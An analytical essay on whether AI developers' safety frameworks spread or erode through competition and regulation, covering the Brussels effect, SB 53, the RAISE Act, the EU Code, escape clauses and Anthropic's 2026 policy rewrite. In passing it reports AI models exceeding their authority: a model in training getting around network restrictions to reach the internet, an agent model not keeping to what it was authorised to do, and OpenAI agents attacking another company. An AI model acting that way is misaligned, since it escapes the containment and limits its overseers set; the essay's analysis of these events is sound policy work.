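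Perkins and Neumayer examined whether this pattern was general among developing countries, measuring where each country's car exports went instead of just how much it traded. Countries tended to have stricter emission standards at home if they exported more cars and parts to places with strict standards, or if their car industries received more foreign investment. This is an association, and countries might have had other reasons to tighten their rules, but the study is better suited to the question than earlier ones that looked only at total trade.

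The California effect seems to be narrower than its name suggests. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of pollution control of all kinds in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. A Michigan carmaker must meet California's exhaust limits to sell cars there, but its Michigan factories don't have to meet California's limits on factory smoke.

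### Five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the global version of this the Brussels effect, because the European Union now writes many of the strictest rules. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, lists five conditions that a government has to meet:

- a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to lose it
- regulators with the expertise and legal power to enforce the rules
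- political support for strict rules
- a target that can't move away, such as consumers, unlike capital, which can
- products or conduct that companies can't easily or cheaply divide between markets.

The first four conditions only ensure that companies obey the rules inside the market, while the fifth leads companies to obey them everywhere else too. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, a 2021 interview, Bradford said the fifth condition is the most analytically important in her theory.

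Sometimes a company legally can't follow different rules in different markets. In 2001, the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had already cleared the deal, but the companies couldn't merge in one country and stay separate in another. In other cases the obstacle is technical. Google changed its data practices worldwide because it had trouble isolating European data. Most often, a company could treat markets differently, but doing so would cost too much. Dow Chemical decided to make all its products comply with European chemical rules, wherever it sold them.

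Companies vary their practices between markets when it is cheap to do so. They pay different minimum wages in different countries, and film distributors used region codes to release different DVDs. Bradford notes that carmakers use different technologies to meet different emission standards, so even in Vogel's main example, companies only partly follow a single standard. A rule also has less influence on companies that sell little in the market it covers. A European rule on recycling old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it influenced Japanese and Korean ones.

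Bradford calls the effect de facto when companies apply a rule everywhere without any change in foreign law. It becomes de jure when other governments adopt the rule, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost.

### A voluntary standard that followed trade

These examples all involve laws, whereas safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. A closer comparison is ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management published in 1996. A company that adopts it sets its own environmental goals, puts people in charge of them, keeps records and checks its progress. The standard doesn't limit how much the company can pollute.

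*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) used data from 108 countries over seven years to test whether trade spread the ISO 14001 standard. Trade encouraged companies to adopt it if adoption was already common in their country's main export markets. If two countries traded equally, the one that sold mostly to places where ISO 14001 was common would be expected to take it up more readily than the one that sold mostly to places where it was rare.

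This is good evidence that a voluntary standard can spread through trade, and that a company's customers affect whether it adopts one. But national data can't show whether a particular factory joined because a foreign buyer asked. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes) also found substantial publication bias in research on this question, so the effect size in any single published study should be read with some caution.

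It is less clear how much the standard changed what companies did. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that adopting it improved their compliance with government regulations. However, Perkins and Neumayer cite a growing number of studies in which private environmental codes did little or nothing to improve performance. Differences between countries may partly explain the mixed results. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own regulations were. A voluntary code might therefore spread widely but have different effects in different countries.

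### When the standard-setter is a rival

Anthropic can't close a market to companies that ignore its framework. If OpenAI ignored it, Anthropic couldn't stop a bank from buying OpenAI's models. The bank itself could refuse to buy them, though, so the closest equivalent to market access is approval from large customers and from the companies that distribute models.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell other developers' models through their cloud services. If one of them refused to host models from developers without a safety framework, it would have some of the power over developers that California has over carmakers. A government department could set the same condition for its contracts, as in the earlier example of Northgate and Calder.

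Unless customers or distributors insist on a framework, most of Bradford's conditions aren't met. Anthropic controls access only to its own products, and it can't inspect or fine a rival. It may prefer strict rules, but it can change its mind when they become expensive. Customers who dislike its safeguards can switch to another developer, whereas California's drivers couldn't avoid the emission rules so easily.

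The fifth condition could still hold. If Calder copied one of Northgate's safeguards, using it in every country might be cheaper than using it in only some. But Calder would first need a reason to adopt the safeguard somewhere, and for carmakers that reason was the threat of losing the California market.

The history of car emissions is therefore poor evidence that one developer can raise standards by example. ISO 14001 is better evidence, but it seems to have spread because companies cared what their customers expected. Few customers for AI models can judge safeguards against severe risks. Voluntary adoption might still spread in a similar way if insurers or large buyers started to ask developers for frameworks.

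### What the laws require

Unlike Anthropic, California, New York and the EU have legal power over companies that want to do business there. The table compares California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Legal duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 |
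| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
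| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

California tells developers which subjects to cover and mostly lets them decide what to promise. A developer has to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages danger from models that only its own staff use. It must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which they could previously break at the risk of little more than embarrassment.

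The EU Code goes further. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must define in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back or withdraw any model that exceeds that level. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

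Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a covered model in Europe. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. By August 2025, the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list of signatories.

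Meta's refusal to sign the Code only partly weakens the case for a Brussels effect, because the company stayed in the European market and the Act still applies to it. But the EU now has to judge Meta's precautions against the Act itself, which is worded much more generally than the Code.

A legal duty to have a safety framework doesn't always lead a company to publish it. Mistral signed the Code but still hadn't published a full framework by mid-2026. The Code calls for a detailed document for regulators, but outsiders may see only a summary or nothing. If they can't read a framework, rivals can't copy it and critics can't use it to embarrass anyone.

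The American laws meet Bradford's enforcement condition least well. California's law covers companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year, and its maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Under the EU's rules, a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, or 3%. A fine will deter a developer from racing only if it exceeds what the developer gains by racing, and a few weeks' lead in AI could easily be worth more than $1 million. However, California has other ways to put pressure on developers, and in November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

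### Which precautions can a developer confine to one market?

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries, so some precautions are almost impossible to limit to one country. If Northgate tests whether its model can help someone build a weapon, the result applies everywhere it sells that model. Security for the weights is similar, since a thief who steals a copy from a server in Texas gets the same model that Northgate sells in Paris. A law that improves testing or security in California or Europe should therefore protect people elsewhere too, though better testing helps them only if Northgate acts on what it finds.

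Safeguards on the finished product are easier to limit to one market. Northgate could run its weapons classifiers only for European users. It probably wouldn't save much by switching them off elsewhere, and it would look bad if someone found out. Bradford lists reputation among the reasons companies keep a single standard even when they could have several. But if the classifiers cost a lot to run or lost the company business, Northgate would be more tempted to switch them off outside Europe. An attacker could then avoid them by pretending to be in a country without them.

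Developers can also withhold a product from a market with strict rules. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 didn't give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models that handle images. Carmakers could rarely afford to abandon California, but a developer that gives its models away loses little immediate revenue by leaving Europe out, so Bradford's theory applies less well to it.

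Reporting duties in one market can partly raise practice elsewhere. A developer can tell New York about an incident within 72 hours and wait two weeks to tell California, but to meet the shorter deadline, its staff must notice and investigate problems quickly wherever they happen. Bradford observed that when two governments are strict about different things, a company that can't separate its markets may end up with a higher standard than either government requires. A developer would be in this position if it used one procedure to satisfy New York's deadline, California's rules on internal models and the EU's rules on outside testing.

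### One policy or two?

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep compliance documents separate from their main frameworks, and OpenAI's covers both California and the EU. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI updated their main frameworks before the legal deadlines, possibly because they wanted one document to serve as both voluntary framework and compliance document. But Anthropic and OpenAI updated their main frameworks too, so the updates are weak evidence for that explanation.

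Anthropic has separated what the law requires from what it chooses to do, but it hasn't written one policy for Californians and another for everyone else. The separation therefore doesn't show that frameworks can be divided by market or that the Brussels effect has failed. California's law requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, with no exception for models it sells abroad. OpenAI wrote one document for two jurisdictions, which also suggests that it found little advantage in treating them differently.

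The separation makes sense as a way to limit legal risk. Anthropic faced no penalty for finishing its evaluations three days late, but if it had made the same promise in a California framework, the delay could have brought a penalty of up to $1 million. A competitor that had promised only to test "regularly" would have been safe. A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less, or to put their more ambitious promises outside the framework.

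If a developer has a single worldwide policy, people in unregulated countries also get the protections that the regulated market's law requires, and breaking the policy could have legal consequences. But the company's lawyers may remove any commitment from the policy that creates legal risk. A law meant to raise the minimum could then make the best frameworks less ambitious everywhere.

If a developer keeps its voluntary framework separate from its compliance document, the framework can remain ambitious because the developer doesn't have to defend every sentence in court. The developer can also weaken the framework without breaking the law, as long as the compliance document stays the same. People outside the regulated market then get the legal minimum through the parts of the developer's work that it can't split by market, while anything beyond that still depends on the developer's goodwill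 and on its competitors. A race to the top would have to happen in the voluntary documents, so changes that appear only in compliance documents are not evidence of one.

### When other governments copy the law

New York's RAISE Act is the best example so far of California's AI law influencing another state's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's Senate Bill 53, and she described it as building on California's framework. The original idea didn't come from the finished California law, though, because New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53.

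Companies have encouraged this sort of convergence. Anthropic, which already published most of what Senate Bill 53 would require, supported the bill. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or made a similar agreement with the federal government. OpenAI wanted to avoid a different standard in every state, as carmakers did in 1967, and it preferred a standard it was already preparing to meet, as German carmakers did in the 1980s.

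New York weakened the most demanding parts of its law, bringing it closer to California's more lenient one. The version that passed in June would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York did keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's.

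## Do developers also copy each other's loosening?

New York weakened its AI bill to bring it closer to California's law. Developers can also weaken their safeguards to match each other. Some safety frameworks have an escape clause that lets the developer relax the framework if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards.

Suppose two developers, Northgate and Calder, have each promised to finish strong safeguards before releasing any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each promise has a clause that lets the developer release without those safeguards if its rival is about to do so. Both expect to finish their models in one month and their safeguards in six. Northgate sees that Calder won't have safeguards in time, so it uses its clause. Calder then uses its clause because Northgate did. Neither has broken its promise, although both might have waited if each had been sure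 the other would.

Standards can also fall in steps. Suppose both companies' classifiers block 95% of attempts to get weapons advice, and Calder lets its rate fall to 90% to save money. If Northgate's clause doesn't limit how far it can relax, Northgate might drop to 85%, and Calder could then use its own clause to go even lower. A rule that a company must stay stricter than the rival it is reacting to would prevent this. Northgate could drop only to 91%, and Calder would have no laxer rival to cite. But this works only if companies can measure each other's safeguards accurately. If Northgate mistakenly thought Calder's rate was 80% and dropped to 81%, Calder could cite Northgate to relax further.

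### How escape clauses became easier to use

METR suggested an escape clause in the 2023 post that introduced the idea of frameworks. The passage quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* would let a developer keep building more powerful models if it thought the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to admit that, so the clause would have been hard to abuse.

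Anthropic's first policy, published the same month, had a narrower clause. According to GovAI, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could trigger this version by being less careful.

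OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this didn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition would have stopped Northgate at 91%.

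The hedged promises in the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gave the companies other ways to justify loosening their safeguards. For example, if Meta was losing customers to a careless rival, it could argue that a safeguard was no longer commercially practicable.

OpenAI's clause came six months after Anthropic broadened its own, which is consistent with OpenAI copying Anthropic. But METR had published the idea before either company did, and Anthropic's clause contains nothing like OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival. Both companies could have started from METR's suggestion.

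### Marginal risk

Escape clauses are usually based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models and other available tools already pose. The idea is reasonable in itself, because blocking an attacker may prevent very little harm if they can get the same help from another company's unprotected model.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it. Suppose the chance of a serious attack each year is 1% if Northgate and Calder both have strong safeguards. If one has weak safeguards, attackers use its model and the chance rises to 5%. If both do, the chance is 6%, because attackers who fail with one model can try the other.

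Calder weakens its safeguards first, which adds four percentage points to the risk. Northgate calculates that weakening its own would add only one more, so it weakens them too. Restoring Calder's safeguards would now reduce the risk by only one point, from 6% to 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its own weak safeguards add one point, but together they have added five.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has some protections against this kind of reasoning. The company must say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other models. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role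 in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

This would make the choice more visible than a private decision to copy a rival. But outsiders can't block the choice, and Anthropic would often have to guess how good its competitors' safeguards were. In the example, if Northgate wrongly believed that Calder's safeguards were weak, it would think it was adding one point of risk when it was adding four.

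### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic never had to use its escape clause, because it rewrote the whole policy first. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table shows the main changes, based on GovAI's comparison.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| A promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Dropped, except for promises to delay that depend on competitors |
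| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state attackers for much more capable models | Moved into recommendations for the whole industry |
| A detailed case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped; the recommendations call for a similar argument at a higher threshold |
| Safety levels set out for two stages beyond current models | Replaced by safeguards for the next stage only |

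Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It loosened its promises about future models but didn't weaken any protection already in place.

The new promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. By July, a model counted as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic would delay such a model in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

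A single careless competitor close to the frontier would cancel both promises, because Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead and couldn't say that all its competitors were being careful.

The burden of proof has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them only if a rival was careless. It now starts with looser requirements and needs good evidence about its rivals before the stricter ones apply. This makes Anthropic more likely to go ahead when it knows little about its rivals, which will probably be most of the time. GovAI describes this change but still thinks the old commitments were conditional in principle.

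Anthropic's main reason for loosening its policy was that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had forced the choice.

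### The argument over the old promises

Many critics on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Other critics said people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise to pause. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the basic if-then structure.

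Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. But he pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had included an escape clause. He had expected the first version to change a lot, and would have pushed for a much less ambitious one if he had known people would treat revisions as dishonourable.

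This is a better defense against the charge that the change violated the policy's wording than against the complaint about trust. People who relied on what employees told them can reasonably feel misled even if the document contained an exception. They also have less reason to rely on the next promise, as do rivals deciding how careful to be.

Karnofsky's case against the old policy is stronger where the policy's goals were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The company would then have been expected to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps to make its safeguards resist them too. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

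He compared this with the ASL-3 classifiers, where the goal was difficult but achievable. The policy got many parts of the company to work on a problem that busy staff might otherwise have neglected. But as the deadline for the higher standards approached, staff could either try solutions that were very unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline moved. He wrote that a runner gets a better 5K time by trying for a personal best than for a world record.

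The same commenter had long argued that the higher security standard was unattainable, and said that Anthropic employees had dismissed the objection. Karnofsky now agreed that it was unattainable and wanted to replace it with something useful, while the commenter saw it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement about what it could achieve. The commenter also questioned whether the classifiers were much of a success, estimating that someone could get past almost any model's safeguards with about ten hours of work, but admitted having thought about the subject for only about five hours.

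Karnofsky's most worrying claim is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. If the company decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop developing or releasing models, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted its staff to be able to report a high risk without automatically triggering a pause.

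On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so it didn't use the uncertainty to avoid all scrutiny. But if a company feels pressure to find its own models safe, that is also a good reason to let an outsider decide. Version 3.0 guaranteed outside review only for highly capable models, and only if Anthropic had removed important information from the public report.

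Karnofsky's reasons for not promising outside review sooner were that reviewers would see very sensitive information, hardly anyone had experience of this work, and many potential reviewers had ties to Anthropic's staff. He said the company was already arranging reviews and wanted practice before making a firm promise. Anthropic later gave METR more access than the policy required, which somewhat supports his reply.

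Critics also worried about the signal Anthropic sent other companies by giving up its promise before anyone else did. Karnofsky answered that a developer with little interest in safety would have abandoned such a promise anyway once it became a burden. He thought waiting until the last moment would have sent rivals a worse message, that a company could drop its commitments as soon as they became inconvenient and nobody would react. In his view, if Anthropic had paused in the political climate of early 2026, it would have looked alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit.

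Some critics replied that Anthropic had made too little effort to change that climate. A company that stops work, saying its models may be approaching dangerous levels, gives politicians a reason to pay attention. GovAI agreed that a pause would have been a credible signal, and doubted that a published report admitting high risk would have the same effect. It also thought Anthropic's own argument about collective action should lead the company to campaign harder for regulation.

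GovAI's researchers disliked the update at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the escape clause, they argued, it would have had a reason to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

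Anthropic has met some of those goals. By April, it had launched several ambitious security projects and finished a report on how to improve its safeguards. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early. It judged that goal met by comparing the system with its bounty programmes between April and September. These are real achievements, but Anthropic chose the goals and decided when it had met them. Meeting them also doesn't stop it from releasing a dangerous model, as the old promise was meant to do.

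### Did other developers follow?

GovAI warned that other companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding anything like Risk Reports. The table shows the main revisions and announced changes to frameworks during the rest of 2026, and the reasons for them.

| Developer | Change | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Stated clearly that it may pause at any time; let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Slightly tighter | Readers' questions about the wording; more formal oversight |
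| Anthropic, May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To describe the threat more accurately |
| Anthropic, July | Narrowed the AI research threshold; stopped giving all regular staff the full Risk Reports; promised to disclose redactions | Mixed | Difficulty defining the threshold; confidentiality in a growing company |
| OpenAI, from August | Began rewriting its framework; added monitoring and stricter containment | Tighter in practice | More capable models and the Hugging Face attack |
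| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached | Unclear | Probably new legal duties |

OpenAI is the best test because it competes closely with Anthropic and had a similar escape clause. In August, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, and OpenAI presented the changes as part of a general tightening. A rewrite at that point could easily have made the rules more convenient for the company, as critics thought Anthropic's had in February.

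Some of these changes were expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI also said its stricter security rules had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

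It is less clear how much of this OpenAI has promised to keep doing. In September, it published guidelines for safer training and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It was still working on a framework that would turn these practices into rules. Anthropic also calls its industry-wide recommendations a "north star". The phrase is too common to show copying, but both companies described strict standards as something to work towards. OpenAI's aspiration, though, came with new restrictions.

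Separating voluntary frameworks from legal documents is a more likely case of copied loosening. In criticisms that appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin said Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. He complained that the compliance framework had no binding provisions on models that only Anthropic's own staff use. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, but it may not have copied Anthropic, since both companies had the same legal reason to write one.

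Several leading developers have weakened earlier promises to pause, but not necessarily in response to Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI added its escape clause ten months before that version came out. By December 2026, there was little sign that GovAI's prediction had come true, and OpenAI, the rival with the best-documented changes, had become stricter. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July. Any developer would have found it hard to announce looser safeguards after that, so a year without such an attack would have been a better test of the prediction.

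### Models held back

Developers sometimes delay models that are nearly ready to sell, so competition doesn't always pull standards down. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

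OpenAI also interrupted training after a model it was training got around network restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The halt was much shorter than the multi-year pause Karnofsky feared, but it affected the work OpenAI's future products depended on.

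OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a leading developer will accept a commercial cost to avoid releasing a model it considers unsafe. It is weaker evidence that the framework caused the decision, because customers might have rejected an agent that ignored its instructions, and another accident could have brought more lawsuits. OpenAI also kept competing, and by December its GPT-6.2 Astra was in Gray Swan's rankings.

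Similarly, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns. He used the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need to slow down together, since companies could make such decisions themselves. But it is hard to judge how much Meta sacrificed without knowing how long the delay lasted, which tests the model failed, or whether it would otherwise have been ready.

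Neither company lost customers to a rival with an equally capable and plainly less safe model, which is the situation escape clauses are for. OpenAI did reach a demanding point in its own framework when it decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that this required stronger safeguards. The company did not have to decide whether to relax them in response to a careless rival that had reached the threshold first.

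Anthropic's policy also seems to have had some effect after the rewrite. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that the company had activated part of the policy shortly before its planned stock market listing. Anthropic announced its pause in releasing advanced models 11 days later. The timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that the two are connected. Either way, a developer that has given up an unconditional promise to pause may still pause.

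### Loosening without a rival

A developer can also lower its standards gradually without copying anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the final launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but by then they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven astronauts.

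Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are at risk of the same kind of drift. They describe four causes:

- pressure to release products quickly
- false confidence from earlier releases that went well
- divisions within a company that keep warnings from the people in charge
- regulators or assessors who lose their independence.

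Barkett and colleagues see a parallel between frameworks that AI companies write, apply and enforce themselves and the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, their example of lost independence. Boeing's own employees had done much of that certification for the American aviation regulator. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

If developers are copying each other, we would expect them to loosen their rules soon after a rival does, and perhaps to mention the rival. If they are drifting, we would expect them to loosen their rules in small steps after a period without incidents of their own, whatever their rivals are doing.

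Much of Anthropic's record before 2026 looks more like drift than copying. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and a dangerous level of ability. Some tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and in October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates. The same revision stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before reaching the previous one. It later excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Anthropic didn't justify any of these changes by pointing to a rival.

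Not all of these changes are signs of declining safety. Anthropic published its reasons for each one, whereas NASA's managers came to accept damaged seals without openly deciding to lower the standard. Anthropic said the self-copying threshold had been set too low to justify ASL-3, which may well be right. Dropping the safety margin is more worrying, because Anthropic did it after finding that it couldn't measure the margin. Its inability to make a reliable prediction was a reason to be less confident about its models, but Anthropic made the rule easier to satisfy.

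Barkett and colleagues don't show that drift is common among AI companies. They chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. Many organisations may relax a rule, find that it was unnecessary and never have an accident. A better test would follow a group of developers from their first frameworks onwards and record whether each change was supported by new evidence about the risk or only by the fact that nothing had gone wrong.

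Version 3.0 doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Karnofsky argued for it for about a year, so it wasn't a gradual change that nobody noticed. Anthropic also moved first, so it wasn't copying a rival's new policy. But the reasoning for Version 3.0 depended on competition, and Anthropic had already been revising its requirements for other reasons.

The two causes call for different remedies. A shared rule could help both Anthropic and OpenAI if they loosen their frameworks because they fear each other. It may do little if one of them is drifting, because that company could follow the rule's wording while gradually accepting more risk. Barkett and colleagues recommend letting safety staff stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want developers to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models, whatever happened with the last one.

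## What happens if some developers never adopt a framework?

Some companies with capable models have never published a safety framework, so they have no commitments to weaken. How much this matters depends largely on whether careful developers can reduce a risk that a careless one still creates.

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued against relying on a race to the top, on the grounds that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls this the adoption problem, because every relevant developer has to take part in solving it. He accepts that competition can make AI safer. When customers complain about an unreliable model, for example, the company hurries to fix it, and then a rival whose model has the same fault has to hurry too.

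Adler cites Meta, which published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. He wrote that if this was a race, it was not a very fast one. Even this example may overstate the effect of competition, since Meta published just in time for the deadline that governments had set at Seoul. Adler wants minimum safety practices for every frontier developer. In another essay that month, he proposed a minimum testing period before release, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind.

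METR never thought voluntary commitments would be enough, and Adler acknowledged that Anthropic hadn't, to his knowledge, claimed they would be. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would need to be backed by formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* found the gap between companies widening, with a few adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic ones.

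OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed rules for governments to adopt. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) likens Anthropic's plan to the way American regulators test aircraft. It is more critical of OpenAI's plan, because most of what that plan needs, including ways to measure danger and organisations to carry out assessments, doesn't exist yet. So there is fairly wide agreement that a race to the top needs a minimum standard, but that standard is mostly missing.

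### Who still has no framework?

In late 2025, METR listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework, and two more that had published something narrower. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. The table gives the most recent evidence for each company.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul or later? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No framework of its own by June 2026; helped write recommendations for the field in November |
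| Mistral | Yes | No full framework by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | No published framework by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | No | No published framework by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes | None by late 2025 |
| 01.AI | Yes | None by late 2025 |
| Inflection | Yes | None by late 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | None by late 2025 |
| IBM | Yes | A summary of its existing rules by late 2025 |
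| Samsung | Yes | A framework for AI on its devices by late 2025 |

The evidence on the last six companies is about a year old, so any of them could have published a framework since. The first four are the clearest non-adopters. Tencent and the Chinese start-up Moonshot may also be non-adopters. Neither was on METR's list of published frameworks, although the Carnegie Endowment had described both in January 2025 as makers of highly capable models.

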